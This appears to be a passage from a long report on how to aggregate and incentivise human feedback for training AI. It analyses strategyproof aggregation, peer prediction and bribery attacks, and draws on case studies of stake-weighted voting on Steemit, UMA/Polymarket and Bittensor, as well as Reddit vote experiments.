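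Under this assumption, only the sign of each median matters. The AI becomes as warm as possible if the median rater wants more warmth, and as cold as possible if the median rater wants less. Each feature is in effect decided by majority vote, so exaggeration is useless. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. With n comparisons per rater, estimation errors mean a rater could still gain slightly by lying, but this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The comparisons must also cover behaviour that no honest rater wants, because a liar might steer the AI towards it.

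The repair gives up some accuracy. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the upper bound on the lost reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first part but quadruples the second, unless each rater does 16 times as many comparisons.

The first part of the bound also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. The median does approach the mean if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but this can fail if they are skewed. Suppose two-thirds of raters mildly dislike safety warnings (a weight of −1) and one-third badly need them (a weight of 5). The mean weight is 1, so including warnings raises the average reward. But the median is −1, so the algorithm removes them, and recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't change the result.

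The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful. An answer usually can't become both shorter and more detailed, and when features conflict, a majority vote on each one no longer guarantees honest reporting.

### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging raters for the effect they have on others. Raters report probabilities instead of picking an answer. For example, a rater who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report (0.6, 0.4).

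They start with an easily manipulated rule, which takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one rater's honest opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the result is (1/3, 2/3). If the first rater instead reports about (0.87, 0.13), the result becomes (0.6, 0.4), which is what that rater wanted. This works against any number of other raters.

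The proposed fee adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each rater then pays for the extra distance their report imposes on the others.

For example, if distance is the squared difference, the best result is the average. Three raters give the first answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so the result is 0.4. Without the third rater it would have been 0.2, so that rater pays a fee of 2 × 0.2², or 0.08. The result also differs from the third rater's own opinion by 0.4, which adds a loss of 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 0.24. Reporting 1 instead of 0.8 would move the result to 0.47 and reduce the loss to 0.11, but it would raise the fee to 0.14 and the total to about 0.25.

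A rater does best here by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The rater's total loss is their own distance from the result plus everyone else's, minus an amount that the rater can't affect. The developer's rule already minimises the sum of these distances when the rater is honest.

The proof covers raters acting alone, but a pair can still gain by colluding. Suppose two raters believe 0.2 and two believe 0.8. If all four report honestly, the result is 0.5 and each rater's total cost is 0.12. If the two who believe 0.8 both report 1, the result moves to 0.6 and the total cost to each of them falls to about 0.09.

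The model also assumes that how much raters dislike an unwelcome result can be expressed as a known amount of money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the fees as taxes, or that an AI company could build them into raters' pay. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, test other parts of the paper but not the fee.

### Paying raters to match the majority

For raters who mainly want money, the problem is how to reward careful work without an answer key. One simple solution is to pay people for agreeing with the majority. In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this for reporting facts such as prices to a blockchain. Users would submit hidden answers and reveal them later, as UMA's voters do, and everyone whose answer fell in the middle half would earn a reward.

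The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Buterin imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who will go free only if they choose the same number from a list of eight. Most people would choose 100,000 because it stands out, and they would expect the other prisoner to choose it too. Buterin argues that the truth usually stands out in the same way. In a common variant, raters stake tokens on an answer, and only those who backed the winning answer earn a reward. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) says the designers of such schemes hope people will coordinate on the truth. UMA's slashing rule also depends on people doing this.

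Truthful voting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own vote. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the false answer, or for everyone to always pick the first option without reading. A rater who cares only about the reward should vote for whichever answer is more likely to win.

A pilot by Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, shows how knowing more than other jurors can be a disadvantage. Jurors voted on whether pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of an internet meme, and lost a deposit if they voted against the final result. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* discusses a portrait of Leonardo Loredan, who held the office of doge in Venice. A juror who knows this history might still vote "not doge" because they expect the others not to know it. Captions explaining the history seemed to help.

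Jurors may also settle on a convention that differs from the written question. Kleros found 11 pictures that contained both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The rules asked only whether a picture contained a doge, but jurors accepted two of the early pictures and rejected the other nine. Later votes were mostly unanimous.

However, Kleros estimates that a juror who always voted "not doge", the most common answer with about 70% of votes, would have lost about 49 more deposits than they gained. Easy correct votes earned nothing when the jury was unanimous, because there were no losers whose deposits the winners could share.

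Paying for agreement is more harmful when people have different tastes. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone knows this. Honest comparisons would put A's reward score about 0.4 above B's. If pay depends on matching the majority, the 40% have a reason to choose A too. If they all do, every recorded comparison favors A, and the fitted gap grows without limit.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

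*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that exploits systems that pay voters for matching the majority. Suppose voters earn 10 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. A briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| Your vote | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 0 |
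| False, without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| False, with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

The bribe makes voting for the false answer pay more, whatever the other voters do. If enough voters care only about money, the false answer wins. The briber promised to pay only if that answer lost, so the briber owes nothing, and the platform pays the usual 10.

Voters need to trust the briber's promise, but they don't need to believe that the attack will succeed, because the briber bears the risk of failure. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that enforce bribes to validators, the participants who vote on which blocks join Ethereum's blockchain.

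An attack that narrowly fails is expensive. If 49 of 100 voters take the bribe and the true answer still wins, the briber owes 49 × 11, or 539. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that rival bribers would face an unusual auction in which the winner gets the result they wanted for free and the loser pays.

Making voters stake a deposit raises the bribe needed to sway them. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with the idea of penalising the minority more heavily when a vote is close, up to the whole deposit. With a deposit of 100, a voter who backs the false answer in a close contest could lose 100 and miss out on 10, so the bribe must exceed 110. A briber who offers 111 would owe 5,439 after losing with 49 votes. A successful attack still costs nothing, but the briber needs ten times as much money to make the promise believable.

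Buterin also considers having voters agree to split almost evenly, so that the true answer wins and nearly half of them collect the bribe. But each voter in the honest half would earn more by switching sides, and a few switches would make the briber's answer win.

The argument applies to voters who want only money. If 60 of the 100 voters vote honestly whatever they are paid, the true answer wins and the briber may owe the other 40 a total of 440. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining had survived despite a similar weakness, perhaps because enough people act honestly. Kleros reported "a fair amount of resistance" to such bribes in its pilot.

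Annotators would be vulnerable to the same bribe if their pay depended on agreeing with one another. But a briber would have to find them and check how they voted, which is easier on a public blockchain than in a company's private records.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction rewards people's answers according to how they relate to other people's. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) traces it to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Its usual standard for truthfulness is weaker than strategyproofness. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) calls a mechanism truthful if honesty is an equilibrium, which means a rater can't expect to gain by lying when the others are honest.

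When raters are paid simply for agreeing, they can earn more by ignoring the task than by answering honestly. Two careful raters who agree on 80% of tasks earn less than two who always choose the first option. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), earlier work proved that with two raters, one two-way question and no information beyond their answers, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty, even if honesty is also an equilibrium.

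Using several tasks lets us subtract the agreement that comes from habit. This example uses the idea behind a 2013 mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Ann and Ben each do the same four tasks, and in each task they say which of two AI answers is better.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | first | first | second | second |
| Ben | first | first | second | first |

Ann and Ben agree on three of the four tasks, or 75%. Comparing each of Ann's answers with Ben's answers to the other three tasks gives an estimate of how often they would agree by habit alone. Of these 12 pairs, 5 match, or about 42%. Subtracting this from 75% gives both raters a score of 0.33.

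If Ben stops reading and always says "first", he matches Ann on 2 of the 4 tasks and on 6 of the 12 pairs. Both rates are 50%, so the score is 0. If they both always say "first", both rates are 100% and the score is again 0. This uninformative equilibrium still exists but no longer earns a reward.

No equilibrium in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism pays more than honesty, but *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that a dishonest equilibrium pays just as much. In the example, Ann and Ben could both swap "first" and "second" every time and keep their score of 0.33. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate on this, and a few tasks with known answers would expose it.

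A more serious problem is that the theory assumes raters know nothing about a task except their honest impression of it. Real annotators can also see which answer is longer. Suppose the first answer is longer on tasks 1 and 3, the second is longer on tasks 2 and 4, and both raters choose the longer one. They agree on every task but on only 4 of the 12 pairs, so they score 0.67, twice their score when they were careful. Two annotators who paste the answers into the same language model could score just as high. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses annotators' use of language models.

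A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can correct for it by comparing only tasks on which the shortcut gives the same answer. In this example, the developer would score tasks 1 and 3 separately from tasks 2 and 4. Raters who always choose the longer answer then score 0, while Ann's and Ben's original answers earn an average of 0.5. The same correction works when annotators use a language model, if the developer knows which one. It can't remove a bias nobody has thought of, and weighting raters by uncorrected scores would give the most biased annotators the most influence.

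A proof that honesty is an equilibrium also doesn't show which mechanism to choose. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that one mechanism may offer a stronger guarantee than another only because it makes stronger assumptions. *Buying Private Data without Verification* notes that this literature generally assumes people care about their payment and not about how anyone uses their answers. A $5 bonus won't keep an activist honest if changing an AI's political answers is worth $50 to them.

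### Experiments with human raters

Experiments give little support to the idea that peer prediction makes people more honest. In a 2014 experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk played a simple peer prediction game. The researchers showed them what they could earn but didn't explain the mathematics. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that the workers quickly coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. Workers told the truth more often when their pay was fixed.

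This is good evidence that people can find a better-paid dishonest equilibrium when one exists. It is weaker evidence about scores like Ann and Ben's, which pay nothing for always giving the same answer. The task was also so easy that fixed pay was unlikely to make workers careless, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* points out. The researchers also didn't tell workers that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real employer would have good reason to.

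A 2020 study tried peer prediction on long-term forecasts, where effort matters more. In its randomised trial on Mechanical Turk, every group had a larger average error than random guessing would have produced. The review concludes that the study gave no convincing evidence that the method works.

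## What the records of stake-weighted platforms show

Tsoukalas and Falk's model leaves open whether large token holders on a real platform are better judges than small ones. Blockchains publish every vote and payment, so researchers can at least see who holds the voting power and how they use it. The best-documented cases are Steemit and UMA. Researchers have also done some early work on Bittensor, a network where token holders score AI services.

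### How Steemit paid its voters

On Steemit, a vote counts in proportion to the voter's locked tokens, but those tokens can belong to someone else. If Alice owns 100 units of stake, lends 50 to Bob and borrows 30 from Carol, she votes with 80. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, read the platform's source code to find out how it turned this stake into money. Leaving out a tiny constant, each vote added the following amount to a post's total:

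stake × voting power × strength / 50

The voter chooses the strength, from 0 to 100%, and voting power is the rationed allowance that frequent voting uses up.

In August 2018, the blockchain created about 53,800 STEEM a day for posts, worth roughly $134,500 at the study's exchange rate. Posts divided this pool according to the votes they received in their first seven days. The author of a post got 75% of its money, and the people who had voted for it, called curators, shared the other 25%. A curator's share depended on when they voted:

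share = (√(B + v) − √B) / √T

Here B is the total before the vote, v is the amount the vote added, and T is the final total. If 100 voters each contribute one unit to a post, the first voter gets 10% of the curators' money and the last gets 0.5%. Curators therefore earned more by guessing which posts would become popular and voting for them first.

To discourage instant voting, Steemit reduced the payment to anyone who voted in the first 30 minutes. A vote after one minute earned a thirtieth of its normal share, and the author received the rest. In the example, this would cut the first voter's share from 10% to about 0.3%, less than the last voter's.

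Li and Palanisamy measured how much voting weight reached posts at each second after publication. The weight peaked at 6 seconds and again at 1,803 seconds, in the first block after the penalty ended. Accounts with little stake mostly ignored the timing, while larger holders contributed more to both peaks.

Nobody can read a blog post in six seconds, although a vote that early may still reflect the author's reputation. The second peak shows that many of the larger holders, or their software, were using the payout formula to time their votes to within a few seconds. These holders took care over when to vote, whereas supporters of stake weighting expect people with more at stake to take more care in judging posts.

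### Votes for sale

An author could also pay for votes. Li and Palanisamy searched 539 million operations by 1.12 million users, from March 2016 to August 2018, for signs of this. They looked for cases where an author sent tokens to another account with a message containing only a link to the author's own recent post, and that account then voted for the post within seven days of its publication. Of 18.2 million transfers, 5.0 million carried such a message and 2.9 million (16.17% of all transfers) led to a matching vote. The busiest seller sold 113,068 votes and earned nearly $1 million, or just under $9 per vote.

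Many sellers had words such as "boost" or "upvote" in their account names. They got much of their voting power from large holders, who lent them stake in return for regular payments. This let holders earn income from their voting power without reading anything or giving up their tokens.

The 16% is a share of transfers, not of votes. Steemit users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so 2.9 million sales over 30 months were a small fraction of all votes. They may have been a much larger fraction of the payouts, because the sellers were voting with rented stake. The search would also have missed any deal with a different message or settled in cash.

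Authors could keep the curators' share of the reward by voting for their own posts. Suppose a full-strength vote moves $1 from the pool to a post. If the post is a stranger's, the author gets 75 cents and all the curators share the other 25. If the post is the voter's own and nobody else votes for it, the voter keeps the whole dollar. On average, a vote for oneself paid four times as much as a vote for someone else. The blockchain shows when an account votes for its own posts, but a vote from the author's second account looks like ordinary support.

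Some of the accounts posting on Steemit were bots. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examined 984 accounts that had written at least 40 posts or replies, using data from February to December 2019. Two annotators classed 325 of them, or 33%, as bots. The sample left out quiet accounts, so this isn't an estimate for Steemit as a whole. The bots also included partly automated accounts and some that ran games and had no need to hide.

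Transaction records alone were a fairly weak guide to which accounts were bots. A classifier that used them was right about 82% of the time, while labelling every account human would have been right 67% of the time. A classifier that measured how repetitive an account's writing was got 90% right, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the annotators had also relied on repetitive text to identify bots.

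### What Steemit's rule changes can teach

Steemit's developers changed the payout rules several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Unlocking stake takes 13 weeks instead of two years |
| June 2017 | A post's claim grows in proportion to its votes instead of their square |
| September 2018 | The early-voting penalty lasts 15 minutes instead of 30, and the lost money returns to the pool |
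| August 2019 | Curators get 50% instead of 25%, posts with few votes earn less per vote, and users get a separate allowance of downvotes |

The 2017 change removed the extra reward for adding votes to popular posts. Under the old square rule, one more unit of votes raised a post's claim by 201 if it already had 100 units, but by only 1 if it had none. Under the new rule, it raised the claim by the same amount in both cases. The change gave small holders more influence, but it also made self-voting worthwhile on posts that nobody else would read. Vote sellers benefited too, because they could set a price without knowing how many other votes a post would get.

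It's hard to say how much of the later vote trade this change caused. The same update cut the number of full-strength votes a user could sustain from about 40 a day to 10. Steemit was also growing quickly, with a surge in new users from April to June 2017. Li and Palanisamy found that sign-ups rose and fell with the price of STEEM, so the user population differed before and after the change.

The 2019 update was meant to make honest voting pay better. It gave curators half the money, which raised the average return on a $1 vote for someone else's post from 25 cents to 50 cents. Voting for oneself then paid at most twice as much as voting for others, down from four times. The higher curator share could not end vote selling, because if the buyer and seller are the only people involved, they still receive the whole dollar between them and only need to adjust the price of the vote.

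The separate downvotes targeted this remaining profit. Before 2019, a downvote used up voting power that the user could have spent on paid upvotes, so downvoting meant giving up income. The new allowance removed that cost, although downvoters still risked retaliation. Kim and colleagues write that downvotes had made frequent spamming unprofitable, and that the surviving bots posted more meaningful text that looked human. That's plausible, but they did not compare bots before and after the change.

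Since all three parts of the 2019 update took effect together, nobody can tell from the records which part had which effect. The developers could have learned more by changing one rule at a time, or by applying a new rule to a random selection of posts. They also had little time to observe the results, because Steem came under new ownership about six months later.

### The Tron takeover

Steem's token holders also elected the 20 main block producers, who ran the blockchain and could change its rules if 17 of them agreed. A voter could support up to 30 candidates, and their full stake counted toward each one.

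This rule lets a single large holder fill every seat. If one holder has 15% of all tokens and backs 20 newcomers, and no rival has more than 14% support, all 20 newcomers win. On Tron, another blockchain, voters must divide their voting power among their candidates, so the same holder could give each newcomer only 0.75%.

In early 2020, Tron's founder bought Steemit Inc., the company behind the site. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company held about 20% of all STEEM, which it had created for itself at the start and had promised not to vote with. The block producers didn't trust the new owner to keep this promise, so they changed the software to stop the company's accounts from voting or moving their tokens. On 2 March, voters replaced all 20 block producers within an hour, and the new producers lifted the restrictions.

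The software change had blocked the company's own stake, so the takeover needed other tokens. Many came from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with their customers' deposits. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, found that the share of STEEM locked for voting jumped from about 50% to 65% that month. They also recalculated each election without its most influential voter. Before February 2020, this changed at most 20% of the seats, but in March it changed almost all of them.

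The original block producers left and copied the blockchain to a new one, Hive, without the company's tokens. Voting power on Hive was less concentrated than on Steem after the takeover, but more concentrated than on Steem before it.

Half of all STEEM had not been used to vote in the elections, but anyone who gained control of it could have voted with it. A measure calculated from past votes, such as the effective number of raters, would not have detected this danger. An AI developer who collects feedback from the public can miss a similar danger, since most users never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a campaign could mobilise some of them at any time.

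### How UMA settles a bet

When a Polymarket bet ends, someone proposes the result and puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the result, it stands. A challenger must put up an equal bond. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

A result passes when holders of 65% of the staked tokens agree on it. An undated snapshot from Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, a third-party site, shows 19.7 million tokens staked, so a result needed 12.8 million to pass.

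*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) covers 3,323 decisions from these votes, all made before June 2026. In 54% of them, the voters decided that someone had proposed a result too early. They chose "yes" in 25%, "no" in 19%, and could not determine the answer in 2%.

At UMA's launch rate of 0.1%, slashing can take most of a frequent absentee's stake but takes very little from an attacker. Polymarket disputes are so frequent that the losses from missed votes add up, and someone who missed 1,000 votes would lose about 63% of their stake. An attacker who staked 10 million tokens on a false answer and lost would forfeit only 10,000. If the attack succeeded, the attacker would forfeit nothing and would collect a share of the honest voters' penalties.

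So the penalty gives people a strong reason to vote every time, but does little to deter someone with a large bet on one result. Another deterrent UMA relies on is that a corrupt decision should lower the price of the attacker's tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss has no fixed relation to what the attacker could win on a particular bet.

They also checked whether UMA's stake was large enough to protect each market, assuming attackers could lose all of it. They took the money tied up in a market as the most an attacker could gain and divided it by 0.65 to get the total stake needed, so a market with $13 million at risk needs $20 million in stake. Of 3,029 disputed markets, 24 (under 1%) needed more than all of UMA's voters had staked. The test understates the risk because UMA's actual penalties are a tiny fraction of the stake.

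### Who decides the votes

UMA's voting power is highly concentrated. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, report that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. Even if the top five wallets had equal shares, the next eight had equal shares, and countless tiny wallets held the rest, the effective number of raters would be at most about 22. The number of independent voters could be even lower, because one person can own several wallets. The comparable upper limit for Anthropic's early pool of crowdworkers was about 31.

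In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a market incorrectly. The market, which had about $7 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed "yes", and the voters upheld that answer after another person challenged it.

CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page describes an account, BornTooLate.eth, that had gathered over 1.3 million UMA tokens to attack a Polymarket market, though nobody appeared to have made much money. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but did not refund the losing bettors.

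Those 1.3 million tokens would be only about 7% of the stake in Betmoar's snapshot, so many other voters must have supported "yes" too. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to back the truth when a large holder visibly supports a false answer. UMA hides votes until the reveal stage, but voters can still announce them. Barron's (2026) describes a later market whose price seemed to move because someone with roughly 10% of the vote declared a "yes" on the chat platform Discord. In the Ukraine case, some voters may also have misread the situation, and the blockchain doesn't show which votes were mistakes and which were cast out of fear.

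### Judges with bets on the result

In May 2026, two newspapers compared UMA's votes with Polymarket's trading records. One was the Wall Street Journal, in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result. The ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

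Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

The two estimates, about 20% and 72%, are too far apart for chance to explain, since Barron's sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The newspapers may have counted different things, because a challenged market doesn't always reach a vote. They may also have differed in how they linked wallets or how large a bet had to be to count.

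Honest voting could also produce 36 matches out of 36, because a voter who thinks the answer is "yes" may also buy "yes" shares. Traders who change their minds can sell before they vote, which leaves only those whose bets agree with their opinions. A better test would compare two groups voting on the same question: people who bet before the disputed event and couldn't easily sell, and people who had no bet. It would also help to know how many tokens the voters with bets held, because a voter with 0.01% of the tokens can't change the result.

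Chepkova describes a prominent voter, known as Scout, who admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on. He argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because people who follow a subject closely enough to judge a dispute are often the ones who bet on it. But the case for stake weighting depends on voters profiting when the result is accurate. Bettors profit when the result they bet on wins, accurate or not, and may gain far more from the bet than they would lose on their UMA tokens.

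Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Webull, an investor news feed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports an independent count of 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, a similarly low 0.4%. Though rare, the disputed events were significant because they had attracted $972 million in trading.

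Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and said improvements were coming. An earlier dispute was over whether President Zelenskyy had worn a suit, in a market that drew more than $200 million in trading. The voters chose "no", although some observers thought his dark jacket and trousers qualified. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected claims of manipulation after that dispute.

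### When there is no obvious answer

The suit dispute raises a problem that remains even if every voter is honest. UMA's design depends on voters expecting each other to choose the true answer. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that many, and perhaps most, disputes that reach such systems have no obvious answer, because people would settle an obvious case without a vote.

UMA's records suggest that this argument goes too far. More than half of its votes ended in "too early", which is usually easy to check against the rules of the bet. Wen and colleagues also asked AI models to decide 259 resolved disputes, using only information from before the vote ended. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 232, or 90%. This doesn't prove that either was right, but so much agreement would be surprising if most of the questions had no clear answer. The argument fits the remaining disputes better,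 and these include some of the largest bets.

In such cases, whoever words the question can decide the result. The blog post *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* (reticulating, 2026) describes a bet on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by 8 May 2026. UMA's token holders, who formally decided the outcome by vote, first favoured "yes". Polymarket then triggered another vote and told them that the note lacked direct authentication. The result changed to "no", and several voters gave Polymarket's clarification as their reason.

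UMA and Polymarket have also disagreed openly. According to CoinDesk, nearly all of UMA's voters decided that Donald Trump's son Barron had probably not been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, but Polymarket said it was conclusive that he had.

### Restricting who can propose a result

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a whitelist that limited who could propose results for Polymarket. Most whitelisted accounts belonged to people with a good record of past proposals, and anyone could still challenge a proposed result. AI developers screen annotators in a similar way. The whitelist addresses the most common cause of disputes, careless or premature proposals, but not the concentration of votes or the conflicts of interest.

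Disputes kept rising. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, already more than in all of 2025. Polymarket was also growing, so the increase doesn't show that the whitelist failed. A fairer measure would compare the share of proposals that voters rejected as too early, before and after August 2025, for similar kinds of bets.

The disputes have since reached the courts. Liu and colleagues mention a bet on whether Strategy, a company with large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any by the end of May 2026. Strategy sold some in time but didn't disclose the sale until after the deadline. The bet was settled as "no", and traders sued Polymarket in July.

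UMA's token holders still had the final say in late 2026. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of voters who were clearly wrong. The penalty would then depend on what happened rather than on how the majority voted. They also estimate that if checking the evidence costs each voter about $1, rewards of $120 or less would get enough voters to check it in 99% of the markets that UMA's stake could cover. The proposal gives up some decentralisation, and it doesn't help with a question like the suit, where a reviewer is no better placed than the voters to know the answer.

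### Bittensor

Bittensor uses stake to weight judgments of AI. Its network consists of subnets, each with its own task, such as generating text or predicting prices. Participants called miners run the AI services, while validators test and score them. The network pays both in its own token, TAO.

For each miner, the protocol finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and lowers any score above it to that level. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The second and third validators together hold 60% of the stake and gave at least 0.3, so the protocol lowers the 0.9 to 0.3. The miner's stake-weighted average falls from 0.41 to 0.26. A validator with little stake therefore can't do much to enrich a miner it favors, but a group with half the stake can.

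Lui and Sun analysed blockchain data from all 64 subnets active at the time in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025). They found that stake and rewards were both highly concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on stake than on performance. Sun isn't neutral, because he runs FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, but anyone can check the data.

This result is partly by design, since Bittensor pays more to validators with more stake. Miners' earnings are hard to interpret because the blockchain contains no independent measure of how good a service is. It records validators' scores, which already reflect the validators' stake. To find out whether the best services earn the most, researchers would have to test the services directly.

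Lui and Sun propose paying more for performance and capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap increased the number of wallets that would have to cooperate to control a majority. But it works only if large holders don't split their tokens among several wallets.

Validators can also skip the work of testing. Scores on Bittensor were originally public, and a validator earns well when its scores are close to everyone else's. A validator could therefore copy the others' latest scores without testing anything and earn as much as an honest one, or more. The developers call this weight copying. If enough validators do it, those holding a large majority of stake may agree on scores that come from only a few real tests.

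Bittensor responded by letting subnets keep new scores secret for a time, so that copiers have only old ones. This works only if the miners' relative quality changes during the delay, because otherwise the old scores are still good enough to copy. A subnet could catch copiers more directly by having validators score some miners whose quality it already knows, much as an annotation company mixes in questions with known answers.

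### Token-curated registries

Earlier projects applied stake weighting to simple lists, in registries of the kind Ito and Tanaka examined. AdChain, launched in 2018, used this method to list trustworthy websites for advertisers. Such registries attracted much interest for a year or two but few lasting users. Their designers had hoped that demand for a good list would make the token valuable and that a valuable token would attract careful voters, but a new registry has neither a good list nor a valuable token.

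### Recounting the votes

Because the records are public, anyone can recount a past vote with equal weights. In Betmoar's snapshot, 22 of the 362 voters held 94.6% of the tokens committed so far. With one vote per wallet, the other 340 voters' share of the voting power would rise from about 5% to 94%.

But the recount wouldn't show what would have happened under equal weights. Small holders can't affect the result now, so many may follow the large ones to avoid being slashed. If all votes counted equally, small holders might read the evidence for themselves, or large holders might open hundreds of new wallets to get more votes.

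A more useful study would test the assumption behind stake weighting directly by comparing how often large and small wallets were wrong in disputes where the truth later became clear, excluding anyone with a bet on the result. Steemit has no true answers to check against, so researchers could instead ask independent readers to rate a random sample of old posts without seeing the votes or the authors' names. They could then check whether stake-weighted or equal votes came closer to the readers' ratings. Even this would not reveal private agreements behind the votes, since cash payments leave no record on the blockchain.

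## Reddit karma: vote experiments and upvotes used as training labels

Every Reddit account's vote has equal weight, so Reddit avoids the plutocracy of stake-weighted platforms. But Reddit shows users how others have voted and uses those votes to choose what they see next. Researchers have tested these effects by adding votes at random, which gives better evidence about cause and effect than the records of Steemit or UMA.

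### How Reddit ranks posts and awards karma

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic. Readers can sort posts by date, by score (upvotes minus downvotes) or by a "hot" ranking that combines the two. In the code that Reddit published until 2017, a post with a positive score s, submitted t seconds after a fixed date, ranked by

hot = log₁₀(s) + t / 45,000

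Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to rank equally with one submitted 12.5 hours later. The logarithm makes early votes count most. A post starts with a score of 1, and the first upvote helps it as much as being 3.8 hours newer. For a post that already has 100 points, another upvote is worth about three minutes. The current ranking probably depends on other signals too, such as how many people comment.

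By default, Reddit puts comments with the highest ratio of upvotes to downvotes first, but it ranks each comment only against other replies to the same parent. Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit initially shows only the top 200 comments, although popular posts often get thousands.

Karma only approximately tracks the votes on a user's posts and comments. Android Authority quotes Reddit's help pages as saying that one upvote doesn't always add one point, and awards from other users can also count. According to Alphr's *What Is Reddit Karma?*, users with little karma can't post as often, and some subreddits exclude them altogether.

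Karma therefore works more like an entrance test for annotators than a rater weight. It's an odd test because it measures how popular someone's writing is, not how carefully they judge other people's writing. Someone can also earn karma by posting jokes in one subreddit and use it to enter a medical one.

### Adding votes at random

A comment with several early upvotes may attract more because it is good or because readers follow the crowd. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly added votes to comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* gives the details. The experiment covered 101,281 comments between December 2010 and May 2011. The researchers upvoted 4,049 of them as soon as they appeared, downvoted 1,942, and left the rest alone. Users then cast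 308,515 votes of their own, or about three per comment.

A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. False downvotes had no clear overall effect because some people followed them while others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science* paper on social influence bias). Users didn't correct false upvotes in the same way, so the advantage built up.

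Part of the effect was a real change of opinion. Taylor and his co-authors followed the same users over time and found little evidence that a false upvote simply attracted more generous voters. But false upvotes and false downvotes both also drew more people into voting, and on a site where most votes are positive, extra voters raise the score even if nobody's opinion changes. If 80% of votes are upvotes, ten more voters add six points on average.

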